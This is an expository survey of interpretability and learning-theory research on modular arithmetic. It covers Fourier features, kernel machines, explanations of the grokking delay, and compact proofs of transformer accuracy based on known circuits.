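4. Each weight is therefore the previous one turned by k/d of a circle, for some whole number k. The horizontal and vertical parts of the arrows are a cosine and a sine of frequency k.

With four places and k = 1, the weights are 1, i, −1 and −i. The signal 3, 1, 0, 2 gives 3 − i, and shifting it one place to 2, 3, 1, 0 gives 1 + 3i. Both have a squared length of 10. With the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the results would be 13 and 11, so the shift would change the output.

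For a group in which order matters, such as permutations, matrices take the place of the angles. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of matrices in the weights of their networks.

The condition in step 2 is needed because the lookup-table network also respects the symmetry of addition, yet none of its units has to be a wave. Raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 turns the weights of the unit that stores 5 + 4 into those of the unit that stores 6 + 3. Both units point to the same answer, so they have only swapped roles. For deep networks, Marchetti and colleagues exclude such swaps by requiring that each first-layer unit affect the output differently. Symmetry therefore leads to waves only in networks whose units can't swap roles, and a large network that has memorised its data may not be one of these.

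The symmetry can be approximate. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks to give the same output for random signals and their transformed copies, with an extra penalty that kept the weights close to orthogonal. They could then reconstruct the group's whole multiplication table from the weights. This worked for three small groups, and usually still worked when they added moderate noise to the signals.

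### Kernel machines that grok

If the waves come from the structure of the task, other learning methods might find them too. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested this with kernel machines, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. They measured the similarity of two inputs x and x′ by

(xᵀMx′)²

where M is a table of numbers that determines which features count. At first M is the identity matrix, and the similarity depends only on how many numbers two sums share in the same position. The sum 5 + 4 is then somewhat similar to 5 + 9 and not at all similar to 6 + 3, although 6 + 3 has the same answer.

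An ordinary kernel machine would keep this M. Mallinar and colleagues used an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine, which updates it by repeating three steps:

1. Solve exactly for the predictor that fits all the training data.
2. At each training example, measure how the predictions would respond to small changes in each part of the input. Average these responses into a table that shows which parts matter and which of them act together.
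3. Use the square root of this table as the new M.

On arithmetic modulo 61, the training error was zero at every iteration. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss barely moved. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100 per cent. M changed steadily from the start towards a striped pattern, in which the entry linking a first number to a second depends only on their difference or only on their sum. Matrices with this pattern are called circulant, and the Fourier transform breaks them into separate waves. Mallinar and colleagues found the same stripes in neural networks with one hidden layer.

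They also tested whether the stripes cause generalisation. They used a random circulant matrix to transform the inputs, then trained an ordinary kernel machine that could not learn features. It generalised better than the machine that had to learn the pattern. A neural network trained on 17.5 per cent of the table reached full test accuracy within several hundred passes through the transformed data, but did not reach it in 3,000 passes through the original data. Since the matrix was otherwise random, the improvement must have come from its symmetry rather than from any particular choice of waves.

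These results rule out any explanation in which grokking modular arithmetic requires layers of units, gradient descent or a falling training loss. They also count against theories that rely on a network's weight norm. They show that a mechanism not specific to neural networks is enough to learn the features, but not that neural networks learn them in the same way.

A proof by Mallinar and colleagues partly explains why the stripes work. They show that, for subtraction, a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes exactly the same function as the angle-adding algorithm using all its frequencies. The proof requires the complete table and a different hand-picked matrix for each answer, so it shows that such features can solve the task but not that the learning algorithm will find them.

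### Deriving the waves from training

Simon and colleagues accept assumptions about a network's weights as temporary tools, but want a mature theory to derive those assumptions from training. The margin theorem relies on such an assumption because it describes the best possible network, not how training reaches it.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* describes part of that route for two-layer networks with squaring units. In one experiment on addition modulo 20, the input encoding contained three waves of different strengths. Training went through a series of plateaus, and the network learned one Fourier feature at a time.

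In a later derivation, *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with the training data and ask which of its statistics affect the gradient while the weights are still small. For addition, the important one is the joint probability of each second number and answer, given the first number. If the first number is 3, the answer is always the second number shifted by 3, so the statistic for each first number is a different shift.

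All these shifts have the same eigenvectors, the patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant. If a shift of one place multiplies a pattern by ω, each entry must be ω times its neighbour. Going around the whole circle returns to the first entry, so ωᵖ = 1. Only the Fourier waves satisfy this, so the derivation doesn't have to assume them.

Once the weights are written in terms of these waves, each frequency in each unit grows almost independently of the others. The three weights u, v and w each grow in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks them. In the simplest case, where all three have strength r and their phases match,

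dr/dt = Cr² − λr

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. Because growth depends on r squared, a small lead soon becomes a large one. With C = 1 and no weight decay, two frequencies that start at 0.10 and 0.08 develop like this:

| Time | Frequency starting at 0.10 | Frequency starting at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.38 |

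This is why a unit ends up with a single frequency, and why the random starting weights determine which one. In this simplified case, weight decay makes a frequency shrink instead of grow if it starts below λ/C. The equation holds only while the weights are small, so the later values exaggerate the growth in a real network.

The growth depends on the curved part of a unit's response near zero, which multiplies signals, so units without it should fail. Wang and colleagues found that networks with linear units barely learned even the training data and those with tanh units generalised very poorly, while those with squaring units did well. ReLU units also did well, but the derivation does not cover them because they have a sharp corner at zero. In a small network trained on addition modulo 7, about half the units developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted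 that frequency for 93 per cent of them.

They also applied the method to a different table, XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. For XOR, the shared eigenvectors are patterns of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis, and the trained networks' weights moved towards these patterns. This is good evidence of counterfactual dependence, because changing the table changed the features as the theory had predicted.

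The account is still an approximation for early training. The exact shifts come from the complete table, but the experiments used 80 per cent of it, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues show that the errors from missing cells average out to zero over random choices of training data, but they need not cancel in a single run, which uses only one such choice.

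### Changing the architecture to suit the task

If grokking is delayed partly because a network can do things the task does not need, restricting the network should shorten the delay. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tried two restrictions on one-layer transformers.

One keeps the vector that carries information through the network at length 1, so that only its direction can vary. It also limits the scores, which then depend only on angles. The table gives the average number of training steps, over ten runs each, before the networks generalised, which for multiplication means reaching 95 per cent test accuracy.

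| Task | Ordinary transformer | Fixed-length vectors, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Permutations of five objects | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | no run generalised in 100,000 steps |

The restricted networks still used waves. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99 per cent of their accuracy on addition. Yildirim concludes that the restriction helps when it matches the task's symmetry, because waves are points on a circle, while the features for permutations are not.

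The failure on permutations shows that the restriction doesn't help training in general, but it is weaker evidence about symmetry. A sphere in 128 dimensions has no built-in connection to adding 1 modulo 113, and the matrices that represent permutations can also preserve length. The restriction may have helped with addition because it limited the growth of the signals, and failed on permutations for some unrelated reason.

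The other restriction makes attention give equal weight to both numbers and the equals sign. Ordinary transformers with this change learned addition in all ten runs without the long delay. Yildirim describes the change as enforcing the rule that a + b equals b + a. But similar networks reached about 99 per cent test accuracy on permutations, where order matters. A network without access to the order of its inputs would get at most about 53 per cent of the permutation results right, because only 6 per cent of pairs give the same result in both orders. The restricted networks must still have had access to the order. Flexible attention does seem to prolong the delay, but this experiment does not show that building in the symmetry removed it.

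### Where the theorems stop

Transformers break most of the theorems' assumptions. Their weights are real instead of complex, they train on only part of the table, and they use attention, which Marchetti and colleagues leave as an open question. Waves appear in transformers anyway, so the assumptions are probably stronger than necessary. Until someone weakens them, the theorems explain the features of transformers only by analogy.

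The analogy clearly fails on the number of frequencies. For addition modulo 113, the margin theorem predicts all 56, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. The experiments modulo 71 showed that the theorem correctly describes the kind of network it covers.

The difference probably comes from how the size of the weights is measured. When units square their input, doubling all the weights multiplies the scores by eight. Morwani and colleagues chose a measure based on cubes to match this, partly because it makes the proof work. Under this measure, several smaller units can replace one unit without changing the output or the total size. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, so splitting a squaring unit into two, each with half the squared size, loses 29 per cent of the output. For one layer of ReLU units, doubling the weights multiplies the scores by only four, so squares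 are the matching measure and splitting a unit loses no output. A transformer passes its signals through more layers of weights, so ordinary weight decay should favour fewer units and fewer frequencies, as long as the right answer still scores clearly above the others. This argument is heuristic, but it fits what both kinds of network do.

It is also unclear whether anyone would have proved these theorems without first seeing the circuit. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain the findings of Nanda and colleagues, so their theorem accounts for a known result. Wang and colleagues say the same of a 2026 analysis by He and colleagues, which explains how frequencies compete within a unit but starts from the Fourier waves. Marchetti and colleagues had a wider motive, because similar features appear in image models and in the brains of mammals. This history affects how much confidence the proofs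 give us that theory could derive a circuit before anyone has observed it, though it doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid.

The XOR prediction is the best sign that it could, but XOR is also a group operation, and mathematicians already knew its harmonics. The kernel experiments show that such knowledge can matter a lot. The features learned for multiplication had no visible pattern until Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers as successive powers of 2, which turns multiplication into addition and reveals the stripes. The researchers warn that features in other tasks may be just as regular, with the pattern hidden because nobody knows the right order.

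## Grokking: what sets the delay

A network can fit its training data early and generalise only thousands of steps later, and neither the addition circuit nor the theorems about waves explain this delay. Researchers have attributed it to the size of the weights, competition between circuits, slow feature learning, model size and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Each proposal has experimental support, but none covers every known case of grokking.

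### A delay with only two weights

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A model predicts the sum of two numbers as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. If the weights start at −1 and 1, training quickly moves them to about 0 and 2, where the model fits its example while ignoring the first number. The weights then drift slowly towards 1 and 1, which have the smallest norm of all the pairs that fit.

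The loss with weight decay λ is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²). If s is the sum of the weights and d is their difference, then for very small steps

ds/dt = −4(s − 2) − 2λs
dd/dt = −2λd

The training error depends only on s, but the model cannot add other numbers correctly until d is close to zero. With λ = 0.01, s settles about 200 times as fast as d shrinks. Halving λ doubles the time d takes to shrink, and without weight decay d never changes.

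Musat proves that larger networks behave similarly when the step size and weight decay are both very small. Once such a network fits its training data, its weights move in the direction that reduces their norm fastest while keeping the training loss at zero. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched this direction most closely during grokking.

### How long the weights take to shrink

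Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already attributed the delay to weight norm. They trained networks with the norm held fixed at each of many values. Above a certain norm, the networks could always fit their training data, but test error was lowest within a limited range of norms and rose on either side. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its norm is still above this range, and it generalises only after weight decay has brought the norm down.

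This suggests that larger initial weights could produce grokking in ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues produced it this way with 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, where test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. The delays were less pronounced for film reviews and the properties of molecules. They also nearly eliminated grokking on an addition task by holding the weight norm at a small value.

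One can estimate the delay from how fast weight decay works. When the training loss is close to zero, so is its gradient, and each step simply multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. After t steps, the squared norm V has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−2ηλt). If V_mem is the squared norm when the network has memorised its data and V_gen the squared norm after it generalises, the shrinkage takes

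t = ln(V_mem / V_gen) / (2ηλ)

Liu and colleagues gave essentially this formula. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives upper and lower bounds of the same form, under assumptions that include weight decay and a nearly linear network. For addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the average squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307. The ratio is 14 and its logarithm is 2.64, so the formula gives a delay of about 1,320 steps. The measured average was 950, which is a reasonable match for a formula with no adjustable constants, although the slower rate of shrinkage fitted to the paper's runs would give about 1,820.

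The law does less well at predicting how the delay changes. The table compares its predictions with the paper's measurements. The last two rows use the total time to generalise, because the paper does not list the delays separately.

| Change | Predicted increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus lowered from 127 to 53 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times |
| Addition replaced with multiplication, modulo 97 | 1.2 times | 3.5 times |
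| Weight decay lowered from 1 to 0.1 | 8.5 times | 6 times |
| Step size lowered from 0.002 to 0.0001 | 20 times, if the norms stay the same | 119 times |

The predicted direction is right in every row. The paper attributes the longer delay for multiplication directly to the larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about a fifth larger, so something else must account for much of the difference in delay.

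All 20 multiplication runs grokked. The paper also reports 15 runs on sparse parity, where the network has to tell whether an odd number of three particular bits in a longer string are 1. None of these runs had a delay, and the norm was larger at the end than when the network first fitted its data. This agrees with the law, which allows a delay only if the norm falls. But the norms were measured during the runs, so the law did not predict from the task itself that parity would behave differently.

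### Circuits that compete for weight

A shrinking norm can help only if the network has a smaller solution that generalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues explain why such a solution might exist in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They compare a circuit that memorises the training data with one that generalises, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. Even when every training answer is right, larger scores still lower the loss, while weight decay penalises the weights needed to produce them. Training therefore strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

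If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, where training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. There was no delay when both tables were equally quick to learn, and the simulated network never generalised when the generalising table was less efficient.

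Memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas a circuit that adds angles works equally well for any number of examples. Memorising should therefore be more efficient only below some critical dataset size. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and selected others whose scores came almost entirely from waves. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but the wave-based networks did not.

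They also predicted from the theory that grokking could be reversed, and called this reversal ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113 and then continued training on only a small part of it. The second stage added no new examples, but if the remaining part was below a critical size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell almost to zero. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, because it does not change which circuit is more efficient.

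Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. In at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training cells, test accuracy rose late and ended up only partial, at 83 per cent in one case. The theory allows this result, called semi-grokking, but does not require it.

This account combines mechanistic and structural explanation. It refers to circuits, and Nanda and colleagues' study of the addition network provides the evidence that the generalising circuit exists and forms slowly. But the explanation of the delay uses only how efficient each circuit is, how quickly training finds it and whether it generalises. Because it doesn't depend on how the circuits compute their answers, it can also apply to tasks whose circuits nobody has found. Varma and colleagues observed ungrokking on many tasks besides addition.

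Varma and colleagues do not explain why generalising circuits take longer to learn, which leaves much of the delay unexplained. Their account also depends on weight decay, although networks can grok without it. They suspect that gradient descent tends towards efficient circuits even without weight decay, though less strongly.

### Slow learning of features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found grokking in networks whose norm was rising. The networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units and learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to a change from lazy to rich training. Under lazy training, a network f with weights w stays close to

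f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. In this linear approximation, the features describe how the output for each input x responds to small changes in those weights. If these features suit the task badly, the network can use them to fit its training data but not to generalise. It generalises later, when training has changed the features enough.

Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy training is by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the network can fit its data before its features have changed much. Lowering α made the delay shrink smoothly and then vanish in the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied. It had the same effect in Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiment, even though Kumar and colleagues kept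 the enlarged starting weights.

The MNIST result suggests that large starting weights may delay generalisation in the *Omnigrok* experiments because they make training lazy, not because the network has to wait for its norm to fall. Kumar and colleagues' simplest network depends approximately on σ²α, where σ is the size of the starting weights, so doubling those weights has about the same effect as multiplying the output by four. *Position* (2025), an argument for studying simplified linear networks, points out that enlarging the target values or shrinking the inputs also makes training less lazy, and describes grokking as the result of poorly chosen starting conditions.

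The theory also explains why grokking needs an intermediate amount of data. In one task, the network had to learn the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. Using only its starting features, it would need a number of examples proportional to D², but if it learns features, it can succeed with a number proportional to D. For 100 inputs, that means roughly ten thousand examples versus a few hundred. With an amount in between, the network can fit its training data early and still generalise later. With much more data, it cannot fit the training examples without also doing well on new ones.

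Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved that networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay can change sharply from lazy to rich training, which produces grokking under idealised conditions. Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) studied how many examples modular addition requires. According to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), Mohamadi's group proved limits on what a class of fixed-feature methods can learn about addition, and guarantees under certain conditions for networks that learn features.

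The weight-norm and feature-learning accounts can describe the same training run. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training in which a fast phase leads to the lazy solution and a slow phase leads to the rich one, with weight decay driving or speeding up the change. But Kumar and colleagues show experimentally that features can also change without weight decay, though they do not give a formula for how long this takes.

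### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye ask how large a model must be before it groks. In their experiments, models well above the estimated size needed to memorise the training data still generalised without delay. They based the estimate on their small transformers' capacity, which they put at 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the division table modulo 113 has 6,328 cells, and storing their answers as if they were random takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters.

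Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how many passes through the data a model needs to memorise an equal amount of random information, and how many it needs to generalise on the real table. Larger models did both faster, but the time to memorise fell more steeply at first. The formulas they fitted to their measurements are

memorising: 2.94 · e^(15.5f)
generalising: 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

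where p is the modulus, P is the number of parameters and f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. For division modulo 113, they give these values:

| Parameters | Passes to memorise | Passes to generalise | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 | No delay |
| 400,000 | 25 | 57 | Grokking |
| 10,000,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | No delay |

Across ten moduli, the model size at which memorising became faster correlated strongly with the size at which models began to grok consistently, though grokking began in models about a third smaller. The formulas also imply that no model should grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. Song and Ye then trained models on larger tables and found no size that grokked in all ten runs at moduli 193, 197 and 199, but five that did at 173, 181 and 191.

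Such a prediction is a good test, even with the exceptions, but the race mostly describes the delay in terms of two other times that also need explaining. Song and Ye fitted the formulas to data and have to recalibrate them for each training set-up. Their measurement of the time to generalise may also include some memorising, because both can happen in the same run.

### When rounding stops training

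*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) identifies one reason networks without weight decay often fail to grok. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. After a network has fitted its data, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between right and wrong scores. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ disappears when added to 1. If a wrong answer scores 17 below the right one, its probability is about e⁻¹⁷, or 4 × 10⁻⁸. The computer then rounds the right answer's probability to exactly 1 and the loss to zero, so learning stalls.

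In the paper's experiments, calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers or replacing it with a function that grows less steeply prevented this, and networks then generalised on the usual grokking tasks. With the replacement function, they did so without weight decay or any other regularisation, so grokking does not require a deliberate penalty on the weights.

This explains why a network may never grok, but not how long the delay lasts when one does. It is also a reason to be cautious about earlier experiments, because when a network without weight decay fails to generalise, the cause may be the number format rather than the lack of any tendency to find the right solution.

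### Grokking without a network

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalisation in linear regression and in Gaussian processes. The linear case was contrived, with two training examples, three irrelevant inputs and starting weights that strongly favoured those inputs. The Gaussian processes grokked with typical starting settings. Removing the penalty on complexity eliminated the delay in both cases.

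"Grokking Beyond Neural Networks" concludes that grokking can happen whenever the search for a model depends on both error and complexity, because a solution with low error may be easier to find than a simple one. Adding random bits to the inputs, which neural networks had to learn to ignore, lengthened the delay. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

Cases like these rule out any account of grokking in general that needs a circuit made of neural units. The accounts based on weight norm and features have exceptions too:

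| Case | Does the weight norm fall after fitting? | Do the features change? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Nanda and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Networks of Kumar and colleagues without weight decay | No, it rises | Yes |
| Musat's model with two weights | Yes | No |
| Kernel machines of Mallinar and colleagues | No gradual shrinkage, because each round solves for the predictor exactly | Yes |

One reply is that "grokking" names several phenomena, because it is defined only by two accuracy curves, which many processes can produce. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, describes an example from Das and colleagues. In a linear classifier, the direction of the boundary between two classes settles quickly, while its offset keeps moving. This movement usually has little effect on test accuracy, but it looks like grokking if many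 test examples lie close to the boundary, so whether grokking appears depends on the choice of test data.

Leon suggests that some of the rival accounts may describe one process at different levels. This seems likely for transformers trained with weight decay, where the norm falls, the features change and one circuit replaces another during the same run. It doesn't work for a linear model, which has no features to learn. In all the cases, a fast process fits the training data and a slower one improves the answers to new inputs, but this nearly restates the definition of grokking. An explanation has to identify the slower process in each case and the reason it is slow.

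### Changing the delay

Many of these accounts pass the test of counterfactual dependence, because when researchers changed the supposed cause, the delay changed too. They therefore causally explain when a network generalises, although most don't specify a circuit. The evidence for the cause is stronger for some accounts than for others.

Kumar and colleagues have the strongest evidence for a particular factor, the output scale. When they changed it without changing the starting weights, the delay vanished. Varma and colleagues reversed the transition by removing training examples, as their theory had predicted. The experiments with 64-bit arithmetic and a different softmax changed whether networks generalised, without controlling their norm.

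The evidence for weight norm is weaker. Liu and colleagues intervened on the norm, but larger starting weights also make training lazier, so their experiments do not separate the two causes. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the experimenters chose the weight decay, step size and task, but only measured the ratio of norms that is supposed to set the delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still called the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear. Song and Ye showed that model size matters by changing it, but they could not change one of the two times while holding everything else fixed.

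Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, show how hard it is to isolate a cause of the delay. They tested all 16 combinations of four changes to Yildirim's transformer with fixed-length internal vectors, running each combination ten times. In the matched comparisons where both versions could grok, networks without the fixed length took 8 to 37 times as long. But no fixed-length network grokked without either weight decay or normalised output weights, and several combinations without the fixed length grokked every time. Fixing the length also changes the scale of the scores, so the faster learning may not come from the geometry.

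Hampton and colleagues also kept training after the networks had generalised. All 25 ordinary two-layer networks passed 95 per cent test accuracy, but 22 of them later fell back to that level or below at least once. Most studies of the delay record only the first time a network reaches a threshold, so an intervention that shortens the delay may not make generalisation last longer.

### Delayed generalisation in language models

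All of these experiments train small models on the same examples many times. Pretraining a language model uses an enormous amount of text, most of it usually only once or a few times, so there is no single moment when the model finishes memorising. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), by Li and colleagues, looks for delays on individual examples instead. It follows OLMoE, a model with many specialised subnetworks, only some of which are active at a time. Li and colleagues measured memorisation with passages from the model's training data, and generalisation with benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

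*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) summarises Li and colleagues' finding as showing that generalisation tends to follow memorisation in this type of model. That is evidence of a lag in pretraining, but weaker evidence of grokking as Power and colleagues defined it. The training passages and the benchmark questions are different kinds of material, and a model might take longer to learn to answer questions than to predict familiar text. Li and colleagues also concentrated on examples the model consistently got right by the end, which makes late successes easier to find than lasting failures.

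Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits that differ in efficiency and speed of learning. Late improvements in separate skills could then add up to a smooth overall curve, without the sudden jump seen in modular addition. Researchers could test whether the lag on individual skills has the same causes as in small networks by changing the output scale or weight decay during pretraining and measuring whether the lag changes in the same way.

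## Proving performance from a known circuit

The compression bounds described earlier can put an upper limit on a network's error on new data without identifying any circuit. To find out what knowing the circuit adds, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used descriptions of circuits to prove that particular networks answer at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Such a proof helps establish how well a network has generalised, which an explanation of when it generalises does not.

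Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible input sequences, or about 16.8 million, and training used fewer than 2.5 per cent of them. The task is small enough to run a network on every sequence, so they knew the true accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, and could compare each proof with it.

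### From the circuit to a shorter proof

Each network has one attention head and no ReLU layer. The head divides its attention among the four numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies each number to the output in proportion to its weight. In the sequence 5, 20, 19, 12, the number 20 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 19 gets nearly all the rest, so 20 should score highest. A direct route from the last number to the output has almost no effect.

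For Gross and colleagues, a proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program calculates a number from the network's weights, and the theorem shows that, for any weights, this number is no greater than the network's true accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Running the network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it makes the longest proof. A program that always outputs zero gives a very short, valid proof, but the bound is useless.

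One proof between these extremes uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The computation then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fifth power.

The shortest proofs also use the circuit. Attention rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on which number comes last. The program can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. It counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. This applies to about 7 per cent of sequences in the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. They devised 100 variants of this approach, making 102 strategies in all.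 The table shows average results for some of them across the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | about 2 million | 34.9% |

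The averaging trick addresses a common weakness of worst-case reasoning. Suppose one part of the network contributes +10 or −10 depending on the last number, and another part always contributes the opposite. The total is always zero, but adding the worst case of each part gives −20, which would require the last number to have two values at once. The trick moves what the parts share into a single term before taking the worst case.

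The savings are much larger for longer sequences. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The proof that checks at most three different numbers took under two minutes and still guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average.

### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs seem to require more mechanistic understanding. They measure what a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values the program still has to calculate case by case. Checking every sequence leaves about a billion values, 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The proof with three different numbers leaves about 16,000, and the shortest proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

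This relationship is partly built into the measure, since a program with fewer cases to calculate will usually do less work. Among the shortest proofs, those with the fewest unexplained values are not consistently the shortest. Most of the reduction in proof length comes from general facts about attention. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that only their shortest proofs contain much about what the network is doing, because the program then has to use the fact that attention gives more weight to larger numbers.

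They also found that more faithful understanding gives tighter bounds. Some of the proofs replace the network's attention scores with one simple pattern that depends mainly on the size of each number. The closer a network was to this pattern, the higher the accuracy a proof of the same type could guarantee. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound. This is better evidence that the measure tracks understanding, because the length of the proof hardly changes.

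Across all the strategies, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give looser bounds. These proofs are shorter because they leave out more of the network, but even a good summary loses some information, which loosens the bound.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and each of 100 unexplained errors raises or lowers that lead by 0.01. If the errors' signs are unrelated, they usually add up to about 0.1, and the network is still right. But a proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for all 100 errors lowering the lead, which would reduce it by 1 and make a wrong answer win.

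Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. They removed the main patterns from each matrix and tried to put an upper limit on the effect of what remained. In the network they examined most closely, raising a number by 1 increases its attention score by about 7 before the network rescales the score. The table compares several upper limits on the leftover error with that increase of about 7.

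| Method | Limit on the error | In steps of one number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four leftover matrices exactly | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best limit without multiplying all four | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | about 400 |

The true error is too small to make the network attend more to 19 than to 20. The last method takes little compute but guarantees nothing, because its limit would allow the error to outweigh any difference between 0 and 63.

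Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't accumulate in practice. But when they replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random values, the error was typically about 1.31, well below the actual 1.85, which suggests that some structure remained. They propose that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which would avoid much of the problem but no longer give a strict guarantee.

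### What the guarantee covers

A compact proof involves no sampling, so it is certain except for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which Gross and colleagues leave for later work. A compression bound holds only with a stated confidence. The proof applies to one network with fixed weights and requires a complete specification of the possible inputs, their probabilities and the right answers.

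The proof does not use the training data, but the result still implies generalisation. If a network gets at least 95.3 per cent of all sequences right and training used at most 2.5 per cent of them, it must get at least about 95 per cent of the unseen sequences right. Because the proof handles inputs in groups, one can also calculate a guarantee for the same sequences in different proportions.

This kind of guarantee is hard to extend beyond artificial tasks because nobody can write down every possible photograph or conversation together with the right response. The proof also can't explain why training found these weights, since it would be just as valid if someone had set them by hand.

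As with compression bounds, anyone who only wanted to know the accuracy could test the network on a random sample. At present the proofs are mainly useful for testing explanations, and Gross and colleagues present them as a measure of mechanistic understanding.

### Verifying addition and permutations

The networks that pick the largest number lack the ReLU layers that make most networks hard to simplify. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a ReLU layer in transformers that add modulo 59 with the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had shown that this layer doubles an angle, but only by running it on every input.

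Yip and colleagues explain how it does so. Let t be half the summed angle. Each unit responds to t shifted by its own phase φ, and its output weights have almost exactly twice that phase. Adding up the units approximates the area under a curve, with one rectangle per unit. For an answer c, the exact area over a full circle of phases is

∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2t − wc)

With four phases, a quarter turn apart, the sum for c = 0 is |cos t| − |sin t|, the rough approximation to cos 2t given earlier. The trained layer has 512 units, and its error is between 3 and 5 per cent on each of its four main frequencies.

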